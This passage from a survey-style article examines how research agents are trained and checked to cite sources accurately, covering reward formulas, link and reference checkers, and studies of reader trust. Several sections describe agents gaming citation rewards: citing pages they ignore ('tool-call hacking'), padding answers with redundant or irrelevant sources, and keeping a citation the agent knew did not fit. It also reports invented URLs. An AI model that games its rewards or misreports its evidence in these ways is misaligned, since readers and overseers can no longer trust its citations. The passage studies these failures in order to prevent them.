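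The added instruction seems to have changed the kinds of errors more than it reduced their number. Sentences with no citation fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors, but citation errors of all kinds fell only from 70% to 60%. The orchestrator apparently began attaching a citation to almost every sentence, including those that needed a different source or more than one.

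## Rewarding supported claims in agent training, from 2025

Hirsch and colleagues changed an agent's instructions, but developers can also change its training. Most search agents train on questions with short, known answers. A run scores 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so a lucky guess scores the same as a well-researched answer.

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, show how this happens. One of their questions asks who took over a scenic riverside road in the early 1970s. The clues lead from a hospital charity to a city famous for its stone buildings, and from there to the road. An agent trained with the right-or-wrong reward recognised the road and correctly answered the St. Lawrence Parks Commission, but it never identified the city as Kingston, Ontario. It suggested Ottawa or St. Paul and moved on. The same habit led the agent to fail a question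 about a spy who had helped a journalist research a novel. It guessed that the journalist was David Ignatius, an American, and cited two pages about him, but the journalist was Godfrey Blunden, an Australian.

Agents often reach the correct answer without finding much of the evidence for it. For *EG-GRPO*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) had an agent attempt 320 training questions eight times each. The agent found a median of 42% of the facts behind the question in correct runs, compared with 26% in wrong runs. An agent can sometimes reach the answer without every fact, but a reader needs all of them to confirm that the answer fits the whole question.

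### Criteria for long reports

A long report has no single right answer to reward, so *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used a changing list of criteria. It first trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to imitate about 16,000 runs by GPT-5. It then used reinforcement learning, with GPT-4.1 writing the criteria for each question after a web search.

During training, GPT-4.1 also compares several of the model's reports on the same question and writes new criteria. Positive ones describe useful content that some reports contain, and negative ones describe bad habits. Software drops any criterion on which all the reports score the same. GPT-4.1-mini then grades each report on each criterion as 0, 0.5 or 1:

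score = sum of (weight × grade) / sum of the positive weights

Suppose a question about morvatide has two positive criteria, with weights of 2 and 1, and a negative criterion for copying long passages, with a weight of −1. A report that meets both positive criteria but copies long passages scores (2 + 1 − 1) / 3 = 0.67. It would score 1 without the copying. The researchers give copying as an example of gaming because it raises citation precision, as it did when Gao and colleagues returned the top search result as the answer.

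Smaller rewards cover format, searching and citations. Reinforcement learning raised the model's average score on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, slightly above the 64.9 scored by OpenAI's research agent. These averages combine citation quality with content and writing, so they are a weak measure of citation quality alone.

### Citation-aware rubric rewards

In January 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a reward that keeps the score for a correct answer and adds a smaller one for evidence. Software builds the training questions by linking facts together, so each question implies a list of what the agent should find.

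This fictional question illustrates the method: "A chemist who trained in a city known for its clock tower developed a drug for heart failure. Which journal published the drug's first large trial?"

1. Before training, a language model splits the question into single facts, with a placeholder for each unknown. Here the facts are that the city is known for its clock tower, the chemist trained in the city, the chemist developed the drug, and the journal published the drug's first large trial.
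2. A judge model, DeepSeek-V3.2, reads the agent's final answer to see which unknowns it names. A fact can count only if the answer names every unknown in it.
3. Software collects the text that the agent retrieved from the pages it cites. The judge decides whether this text supports each remaining fact, with the names filled in.
4. Software starts from the final answer and follows supported facts that share a name. A fact counts only if such a chain connects it to the answer.

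The last step prevents an agent from earning credit for naming London, which has a famous clock tower but might be unrelated to the answer.

The evidence score is the share of all the facts that pass every step. Zhang and colleagues give it a weight of 0.3. They use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method in which the agent attempts each question several times and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. Their version, C-GRPO, calculates each attempt's reward as:

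reward = 0.7 × answer + 0.3 × answer × (evidence score / best evidence score in the group)

Here "answer" is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The table shows three attempts at the question about the journal.

| Run | What the agent does | Evidence score | Answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Names the city, chemist, drug and journal, and cites support for every fact | 4/4 | Right | 0.7 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.00 |
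| B | Names only the drug and the journal, and cites the trial | 1/4 | Right | 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.775 |
| C | Finds a different chemist who fits every fact except the clock tower | 3/4 | Wrong | 0 |

The average reward is 0.59, so training still reinforces the shortcut in run B, though less than it reinforces run A. If the group contained only A and B, the average would be 0.89 and training would discourage the shortcut. The comparison would also fail if no attempt scored above 1/4 for evidence, because B would then have the best score in its group and receive the full reward of 1.

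### The link limit and the zero for wrong answers

The judge checks each fact against the combined text of all the cited pages, so an agent could get a higher reward by citing every page it opened. To limit this, the software extracts at most 20 links from an answer.

Below that limit, an irrelevant link carries no penalty. The agent can also put a link beside a sentence that the linked page doesn't support without lowering the evidence score, as long as another cited page supports the fact. This makes the reward much more lenient than tests that check each link separately.

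Run C earns nothing because rewarding good evidence for wrong answers can mislead the agent. Early in training, all the attempts at a hard question may fail. If run C kept its evidence reward and no other attempt had evidence that counted, C would have the best evidence score in its group and earn the full 0.3 while the others earned zero. Training would then reinforce a wrong answer.

The researchers tested this on four search benchmarks, including BrowseComp, a set of questions about hard-to-find facts. When they gave the evidence reward to wrong answers too, the average accuracy of their 4-billion-parameter agent fell from 36.6% to 27.1%, below the 30.3% it scored before reinforcement learning. Removing the chain requirement reduced accuracy to 31.9%, because agents learned to name things that fitted single facts but had no connection to the answer.

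*OpenReward* (2025) describes a similar rule for agents that learn to grade long answers. These agents earn a reward for using tools only if their final judgment is right. They searched too much when they earned the tool reward regardless of their judgment, and too little when they earned a reward only for the judgment.

### More right answers

Zhang and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3 with each reward. The table gives average accuracy on the four benchmarks when the agents could use up to 64,000 or 128,000 tokens. They used the 64,000-token limit during reinforcement learning.

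| Agent and limit | Before reinforcement learning | Reward for right answers only | Mixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, 64,000 tokens | 22.8% | 27.8% | 32.8% |
| 4 billion parameters, 128,000 tokens | 30.3% | 28.7% | 36.6% |
| 30 billion parameters, 64,000 tokens | 29.3% | 35.6% | 38.2% |
| 30 billion parameters, 128,000 tokens | 37.6% | 37.0% | 43.0% |

Rewarding only correct answers improved performance at the length used in training but slightly reduced it at the longer length. Agents trained this way made fewer and fewer tool calls, which is consistent with their having learned shortcuts. With the mixed reward, tool calls fell at first and then kept rising.

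The small agent's gains may be somewhat too high, because the paper compares weights for the evidence reward on the same four benchmarks. Weights of 0.1 and 0.5 gave averages of only 30.8% and 32.4%, so the method seems sensitive to this choice.

Luo and colleagues also trained agents with the mixed reward and found smaller gains. Across five benchmarks, it beat the reward for right answers by an average of 1.3 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 1.8 points for the larger one, though on one benchmark it did worse at both sizes. This was not an exact replication, because they used different training questions and were promoting a rival method. Still, the results suggest that the original gains of 6 to 8 points at the longer limit may not carry over to other training data.

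Their own method rewards the search step at which each required fact first appears, so finding the same fact again earns no reward. It beat the mixed reward by an average of 3.7 points for the small model and 1.8 for the larger one. But it rewards the agent for finding a fact even if the final answer doesn't cite it.

### Slightly better evidence

Better accuracy does not show that the citations improved, so Zhang and colleagues examined the evidence on BrowseComp questions that all versions of the larger agent had answered correctly. Each question contained about ten facts.

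| Version of the agent | Pages cited | Facts with support | Facts with support and a chain to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Reward for right answers only | 3.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Mixed reward | 4.3 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

The mixed reward did better than the reward for right answers, partly because the reward for right answers made the agent worse. Training with the mixed reward added less than half a supported fact per question compared with the agent before reinforcement learning. Even after this training, about half of the facts in the agent's correct answers were either unsupported or unconnected to the answer.

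This comparison also measures nearly the same thing as the reward. It does not show whether each link supports the sentence beside it. The agents scored higher on DeepResearch Bench too, but only on its measure of report quality, which does not assess citations.

The evidence score can miss a bad citation, as one of the paper's examples of a "fully solved" question shows. The question about the spy describes a husband who accidentally revealed himself to a group of foreign officers in Asia. In the page the agent found, an old acquaintance recognises him in Shanghai. The agent notes the mismatch in its reasoning, then proposes citing the page anyway. The final answer is right and its citations look thorough, but this one does not support the clue.

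### DeepRubric's citation reward

In *DEEPRUBRIC* (June 2026), Zhu, Wei and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to write long reports, using about 9,000 research questions. They first collected documents on a topic, then had a language model write both the question and the grading criteria from those documents. Meeting the criteria counted for half of the reward, citations for a fifth, and format and searching for the rest.

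The citation reward, adapted from DR Tulu's, combines support with format:

citation reward = 0.6 × support + 0.4 × validity × (0.7 + 0.1 × spacing + 0.2 × count)

A judge model scores how well each claim is supported, and a factual claim without a citation scores zero. The validity score depends mainly on whether the citations point to passages the agent retrieved. The spacing score measures how evenly the citations are spread through the report, and the count score reaches its maximum at six sources.

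A report in which every sentence cites a real but irrelevant passage scores 0 for support, but it still receives a reward of 0.4 if it has six evenly spaced sources. A report with full support from a single source receives about 0.9. Support therefore matters most, but an agent that already cites accurately can still increase its reward by adding sources and spreading them out. The judge reads all the passages cited for a claim together, so an irrelevant passage cited alongside a good one is not penalized.

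The table compares citations on ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of scientific questions. A "step" is one round of reinforcement learning.

| System | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search | 53.7% | 40.3% |
| DR Tulu before reinforcement learning | 65.3% | 51.6% |
| DR Tulu after 1,000 steps | 90.6% | 76.1% |
| DR Tulu after 1,900 steps | 88.6% | 73.7% |
| DeepRubric before reinforcement learning | 83.9% | 61.4% |
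| DeepRubric after 140 steps | 91.5% | 72.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 77.4% | 43.1% |
| Ai2 ScholarQA | 92.4% | 81.2% |

Both agents cited much better after reinforcement learning, but they trained on all the rewards at once, so the table does not show how much the citation reward contributed. Between 1,000 and 1,900 steps, DR Tulu's average score on three benchmarks rose from 66.5 to 68.2, even though its citations became slightly worse.

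The comparison with OpenAI's agent is rough, because commercial systems usually link to whole pages, while DR Tulu cites short passages. Ai2 ScholarQA did best on both measures. It follows a fixed sequence of steps using Claude Sonnet, a much larger model, so training is not the only way to get accurate citations.

### Independent and conflicting sources

None of these rewards checks whether two sources are independent, or whether the agent ignored a page that disagrees. Zhao and colleagues designed a reward that checks both in October 2026. A judge checks an answer against up to six questions and stops at the first one the answer fails. The answer's grade is the number of that question, or 7 if it passes all six.

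The table illustrates each failure with the claim that morvatide cut hospital admissions by 12%. The last column shows where the 256 correct answers from Tencent's Yuanbao assistant failed.

| Grade | What the judge checks | Example of a failure | Yuanbao answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The main claim cites a retrieved page on the topic | The claim has no link | 23 |
| 2 | At least two cited pages support it | Only the journal article | 4 |
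| 3 | The pages have independent origins | The article and a newspaper story based on its press release | 85 |
| 4 | The answer mentions any conflict between the retrieved pages | It leaves out a second trial that found no effect | 32 |
| 5 | It summarises agreement accurately, or specifies which source takes which side | "Some studies disagree" | 25 |
| 6 | It weighs conflicting sources by authority and date | It trusts an old blog post over a newer review by a regulator | 2 |
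| 7 | Passes every check | – | 85 |

The 85 answers graded 3 (33.2%) were those that cited several links with too few independent origins. An answer can pass the sixth check without choosing a side if it explains that the evidence is too weak to settle the conflict and says what is missing.

The order of the checks can reward adding a redundant source. An answer that cites only the original journal article gets a 2. Adding a newspaper story based on the same press release raises the grade to a 3, although it gives the reader no more evidence. The reward is (grade − 1) / 6, so the newspaper story adds 0.17.

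The first check also accepts any page on the right topic. The judge does not look for exaggerated claims until the fifth check, so it can credit an answer for several sources before it finds that the claim is exaggerated.

Yuanbao's logs contained few failures at the later checks, so the researchers created training examples by adding documents and rewriting answers, and used these to train Qwen3-4B as the reward model. Its accuracy at giving the exact grade rose from 38.3% to 83.9% on a separate set of 1,160 examples. It was least accurate at checking whether an answer summarised agreeing sources correctly, the check closest to an ordinary test of support.

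### What raised the grades

Zhao and colleagues then used this reward to train Qwen3-8B to write answers from documents that a search had already found. The model could not search again. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded its answers to 512 questions before and after training, and their average grade rose from 2.83 to 4.19.

| Grade | Answers before training | Answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 186 | 20 |
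| 2 | 42 | 4 |
| 3 | 123 | 172 |
| 4 | 63 | 110 |
| 5 | 53 | 123 |
| 6 | 20 | 33 |
| 7 | 25 | 50 |

Much of the improvement came from the model citing sources in more of its answers. Among answers that passed the first check, the average grade rose only from 3.88 to 4.32. If the model had only failed that check less often, and the newly cited answers had scored like the others, the overall average would have reached about 3.77, accounting for roughly two-thirds of the gain.

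Small models can fail to cite even when their reasoning includes a plan to do so. In a related test of Qwen3-4B, 74 of 256 runs included such a plan, but only eight of those 74 answers contained a citation marker. Training can probably fix this failure more easily than it can teach a model to recognise independent sources.

Still, the number of answers graded 5 or higher rose from 98 to 206, so the model also seems to have learned to handle sources better. To test this, Zhao and colleagues propose an "honest ceiling". If every retrieved page that supports the answer traces back to one press release, no truthful answer can earn more than a 3. A higher grade means the judge made a mistake or the model presented copies as independent evidence.

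This check is especially important because the model could not look for another source. It could score above 3 on such a question only if the reward model made a mistake, and training would then reinforce whatever caused the mistake. The paper describes the check but does not report its result, so it is unclear how much of the gain is real.

The experiment also does not show that the answers became more accurate, and its data came from one service and were mostly in Chinese.

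### Ways to game these rewards

An agent should earn little under these rewards for inventing sources, because the software or the judge compares its citations with pages it has retrieved. This removes one danger of simply rewarding more citations, which is that the agent will make them up. In an experiment by Naboulsi, asking for citations raised the fabrication rate by 47.8 points more in post-trained models than in base models.

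An agent can still cite a real page without using it. In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) use the term "tool-call hacking" for when an agent earns its reward by calling search tools but ignores the results. They require the agent to state after each search whether the results helped and, if so, which ones. An agent could satisfy that rule by naming any result, so they use a second reward to test whether the statement depends on the evidence.

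Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.9 that a page about morvatide is helpful. Software then replaces the useful evidence with something worse and measures the agent's probability again. The reward is the drop in probability, so it is 0.6 if the probability falls to 0.3 and zero if it stays at 0.9. This discourages the agent from approving pages automatically, but the agent could judge a page correctly and still take its answer from memory. Ma and colleagues therefore also reward consistency between the final answer and the cited evidence, although an answer from memory can be consistent with the evidence too.

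The judge can also miss false details. Zhu and colleagues changed three to five facts, such as names and dates, in each of 750 reports. Under their criteria, the altered report scored at least as high as the original in 46 cases. Under criteria that a model had written from the question and a web search, this happened in 99 cases. Such errors would not lower an agent's reward in those cases, because the criteria cover only part of what a report says.

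In an early version of Zhao and colleagues' training data, about 81% of the answers that failed the sixth check used emphatic language. A reward model trained on it could have learned to penalise the tone instead of the poor choice of source, and an agent could then have raised its score just by sounding neutral. The researchers therefore rewrote the examples in a neutral tone. A simple rule about date formats and text length could also identify 90.5% of the documents they had added, so they matched the style of those documents to the real ones.

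Nearly all of these results depend on judge models. Grading answers for accuracy is much easier than grading evidence, because GPT-5 only had to compare a short answer with a known one, while a judge of evidence has to read the pages and decide what they support. Zhang and colleagues checked 164 of their judge's decisions about support by hand and agreed with 95.1% of them, but those decisions came from ten runs by the agent before reinforcement learning. Training also rewards answers that the judge wrongly accepts, so the judge could be less accurate on the trained agent's answers.

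## Checking citations after they are written

Software can also check the citations in a finished answer, whichever model wrote it. The simplest check is to request each linked page and see whether it loads.

### Dead links and invented addresses

Rao and colleagues checked ten systems' answers to the tasks in DeepResearch Bench. They used the Wayback Machine to distinguish pages that no longer loaded from invented addresses.

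| System | Addresses cited | Dead, with no archived copy | Dead, with an archived copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 336 | 5.4% | 0.0% |
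| GPT-4.1 mini with search | 296 | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 13.3% | 5.2% |

If every dead address with no archived copy was invented, the two research agents invented 10.7% of their addresses and the eight models with ordinary search invented 4.8%. The agents' higher rate comes from Google's agent, which supplied almost three-quarters of their addresses. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight models. The researchers suggest that Google's agent may have combined addresses it had read to form new ones, while OpenAI's may cite only pages it has visited, but they could not see how either system worked.

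The archive had no copy of any dead page cited by the four GPT models. This suggests that the models generated those addresses themselves, because a search engine's index would normally include some pages that had since gone offline. The samples are small, though, with 18 to 35 dead links per model.

A second test covered 168,021 web addresses from three newer models. The share of dead links, counting both kinds, varied by subject. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.

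### A link checker for models

Rao and colleagues then released urlhealth, an 83-line link checker. If a website returns a "page not found" error, the tool looks for an archived copy of the page. It labels the link "dead" if it finds one and "likely hallucinated" if it doesn't. If the website returns any other error or does not respond, it labels the link "unknown".

Three models could use the tool to check their links and replace bad ones while answering 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper's breakdown for GPT-5.1 lists 0.6% of links as dead and another 1.8% as likely hallucinated, so the true figure after checking may be 2.4%, which would still be a large improvement.

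A model also has to act on the results. GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged. After up to 14 rounds of correction, 7.5% of its links still did not work, including 48 that it had invented.

The tool could not classify 10% of Gemini's links and about 20% of the other two models' links. The researchers opened 600 unclassified links from answers written without the tool in a real browser. Of these, 32% loaded normally, 11% were dead, and 57% led to a paywall or a page that blocks automated visitors. If 11% of GPT-5.1's unclassified links were also dead, those dead links would make up about 2% of all its links. Some of the blocked addresses could be invented too, because a paywall shows that the website works but not always that the article exists.

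A working link does not guarantee that the page supports the claim. A model can replace a dead link with any page that loads, and Rao and colleagues did not check whether the new pages supported the claims. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, almost all the works that the models cited existed, but 15.9% of those did not support the claim. The judge model read only titles and abstracts, so it may have missed support in the full text.

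### Genuine references flagged as fake

A link can also lead to a real paper whose title and authors don't match the reference. *CiteCheck* (2026) uses a second model to review the first model's verdicts because the first sometimes accepts such references.

*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that compares all the main details of a reference. One model extracts the title, authors, venue, year and any link. The system then looks for a match among references it has already verified, then on the web, then in Google Scholar and similar catalogues. It labels a reference fake if it finds no such work or if the details do not match, though it allows some differences in names and dates. It does not test whether the cited work supports the claim.

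The researchers tested citation checkers on 2,889 genuine and 467 fake references from real manuscripts. They also built a test from clean database records and created its fake references by altering titles, authors and other details.

| Checker | Fakes caught in real manuscripts | Genuine references flagged in real manuscripts | Genuine references flagged in the constructed test |
|---|---|---|---|
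| CiteAudit | 95.1% | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.4% | 47.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% | 14.3% | 14.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.7% | 26.2% | 93.8% |
| GPTZero, a commercial tool | 72.4% | 47.0% | 17.4% |

GPT-5.2 flagged none of the genuine references in the constructed test but almost half of those in real manuscripts. Shi and colleagues argue that their constructed test is realistic because GPTZero caught the same share of fakes in it as in real manuscripts. That comparison covers only fakes, and the table shows that the constructed test poorly predicts how often genuine references will be flagged.

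Even a 5% false alarm rate is a problem when invented references are rare. If 4 in 1,000 references are invented, roughly the share that Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimated for arXiv in 2025, CiteAudit would catch nearly all of them but also flag about 51 genuine ones. If an editor rejected every flagged reference, more than nine in ten of those rejected would be genuine.

*Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026), which describes another checker, warns that a "hallucinated" verdict could harm an author's reputation if it is wrong, and recommends that a person verify every such verdict. Naboulsi found that when a judge model's web search degraded, the model failed to confirm real works and so called too many references fabricated.

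### Comparing the claim with the source

Checking whether a cited work supports a claim is harder because the software has to find the work, locate the relevant passage and understand what the citing sentence attributes to it. In *CiteGuard*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2025) first asked GPT-4o to judge citations from computer science papers. It accepted no wrong citations, but it accepted only 16–17% of the correct ones when it saw the abstract and 36–38% when it saw the full text. Small differences in terminology could mislead it.

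Like the later AttriCite, CiteGuard takes a passage with its citation hidden and searches for the cited paper. It can suggest several candidates. It can also search for phrases inside papers through Semantic Scholar, which helps when it can't open the PDF. With DeepSeek-R1, its first suggestion matched the author's citation for 68.1% of 130 passages, compared with 69.2% for people.

CiteGuard is impressive as a search tool but would make a poor automatic filter. In 76.9% of cases, its first five suggestions included the paper the author had cited, so a journal that flagged every citation missing from those suggestions would question almost a quarter of the authors' choices. A match also doesn't show that the paper supports the claim.

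*Understanding before verifying* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why checkers that compare a claim directly with its source often reject accurate citations. In the sentence "Hospitals are short of beds, so doctors should consider morvatide, which cut admissions by 12% [3]", the source supports only the claim that morvatide cut admissions by 12%, but a checker may search for evidence about bed shortages and fail the citation when it finds none.

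Their system first rewrites the sentence as "The study reports that morvatide cut admissions by 12%", then looks for evidence. The rewriting removes the citing author's argument, makes the study the subject, and joins the remaining claims with "and" so that the checker considers each one. They tested the system with 18 classifiers on expert-labelled citations. Compared with the usual method, it raised the average F1 score by 12% for small classifiers and 10% for language models. The system also used a language model to find the evidence, so the rewriting may not account for the whole gain.

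### Papers behind paywalls

A checker needs a paper's full text to compare the paper with a claim. *RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) describes a tool for peer reviewers that looks for the full text of every cited work. It found the full text for 57.6% of 992 references. The share was 86% in computer science and physics, but 35% in biomedicine. More than half of the papers it didn't find had no free copy online. Most of the others had a free copy that the tool missed.

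When RefVerifier had the text of a cited source, it used GPT-5.6-terra to check whether that text supported the claim. On eight manuscripts, the model's verdicts matched a human annotator's 71% of the time. Most of the disagreements came from excessive caution, with the model rating 25 of 118 claims "partially supported" where the annotator had chosen "supported". A typical manuscript took 11 minutes, mostly to find and download papers.

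BibAgent, a system described in the survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), checks citations to paywalled papers by reading later papers that cite them, and can decline to give a verdict. According to Rao and colleagues, its accuracy is nearly perfect for papers it can open and 66–80% for those behind a paywall. But its test contains only wrong citations, so a checker that rejected everything would score 100%.

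Later papers can also repeat a mistake. He and colleagues give the example of a 1980 letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine* that many authors later cited as evidence that opioids carry a low risk of addiction. A checker that relied on those later papers could have confirmed the misreading.

### Bad citations that remain

Suppose a collection of reports contains 1,000 citations. Forty are to works that do not exist, 160 are to real works that do not support the claim, and 800 are to real works that support it. A reference checker catches 95% of the invented works and wrongly flags 5% of the real ones, about the same rates as CiteAudit. A person reviews every flagged citation and removes only the invented ones.

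A second checker then compares the remaining claims with their sources, but it can read only 60% of the real works. When it can read the source, it catches 75% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 20% of supported ones. The 75% is an assumption, while the 20% is close to RefVerifier's rate of excessive caution. A person again reviews the flags and removes only the bad citations.

| Stage | Citations flagged | Bad citations removed | Bad citations that remain |
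|---|---|---|---|
| Before checking | – | – | 200 of 1,000 (20.0%) |
| After the reference check | 86 | 38 | 162 of 962 (16.8%) |
| After the support check | 168 | 72 | 90 of 890 (10.1%) |

The reference checker catches nearly all the invented works but barely improves the collection, because most of the bad citations are to real works. The number that remain after both checks is:

invented × (1 − share caught) + unsupported × (1 − share readable × share caught)

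Here that is 40 × 0.05 + 160 × (1 − 0.60 × 0.75) = 2 + 88 = 90 bad citations remaining. If the second checker could read every work, 42 would remain. Even a perfect judge would leave 66 if it could read only 60% of the works, so better access to papers would help more than a better judge.

In this example, a person reviews 254 flagged citations and removes the 110 bad ones without making any mistakes. A developer could instead delete every flagged citation automatically, but that would also remove many good ones.

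### How often readers check

Readers have to catch any citation errors that software misses. In *Search Engines in an AI Era*, an early study of how people use search engines that answer in prose, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2024) watched 21 people each use You.com, Perplexity or Bing Copilot alongside Google. All the participants had a doctorate or were working towards one. They asked questions about their own fields and public debates, and described their reactions aloud.

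The sessions with experts revealed 16 weaknesses in the three engines, and an automated test then found that they often cited sources inaccurately and made unsupported claims. On debate questions, they gave one-sided answers 50–80% of the time. But the researchers encouraged the experts to explore the results and click on links, so the study shows more about the engines' faults than about how often ordinary readers notice them.

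In March 2024, Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask GPT-4 ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10 (*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, 2025). Some participants saw no citations, while others saw one or five. Some of those who saw citations were given links to random pages from other people's questions.

Readers trusted answers with citations more, even when the links were random, although random links increased trust less than relevant ones. Five citations increased trust no more than one. The relevant links came from Google searches for the finished answers, so GPT-4 had not used either kind of link to write its answers.

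Ding and colleagues counted a citation as checked if a participant moved the mouse over its number, which showed the web address. Even by this generous standard, people checked citations in only 9.8% of the answers that had them. Trust was lower for answers whose citations people had checked. When the citations were random links, checked answers had an average trust score of 7.55, not significantly different from 7.73 for answers without citations. Seeing an irrelevant address may have cancelled the trust that the citation added, but people who already doubted an answer may also have been more likely to check it. Participants chose whether to check, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

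A much larger experiment found that broken or invented links raise trust in AI answers as much as valid ones. For *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 Americans answers from Google's AI Overviews on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Adding links also made people more willing to share the answers, whether or not the links were valid. One possible reason the earlier study's result differed is that Ding and colleagues' random links were often about an obviously unrelated subject, while an invented link can look relevant.

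In Li and Aral's study, links encouraged some checking. People who saw them clicked more and spent longer on the results than people who saw the same kind of answer without links. But people who trusted the answers more spent less time evaluating them. Li and Aral also tried highlighting text to show how confident the model was. This lowered trust, but people also clicked less and spent less time on the results.

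Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, found that users of newer chatbots also check few references. In their study, which used data from July 2025, 12 students judged the accuracy of answers from nine systems. The students checked references most often with ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, where they hovered over about 22% and clicked on about 12%. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems with less accurate references. The sample is tiny, but the students were asked to assess accuracy, so people without that task might check even less.

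Opening a few links is unlikely to expose a bad citation. Suppose an answer has 20 citations, two of them bad, and a reader opens two at random. The chance of opening at least one bad citation is 1 − (18/20 × 17/19), or about 19%, and the reader would still have to notice that the page does not support the claim.
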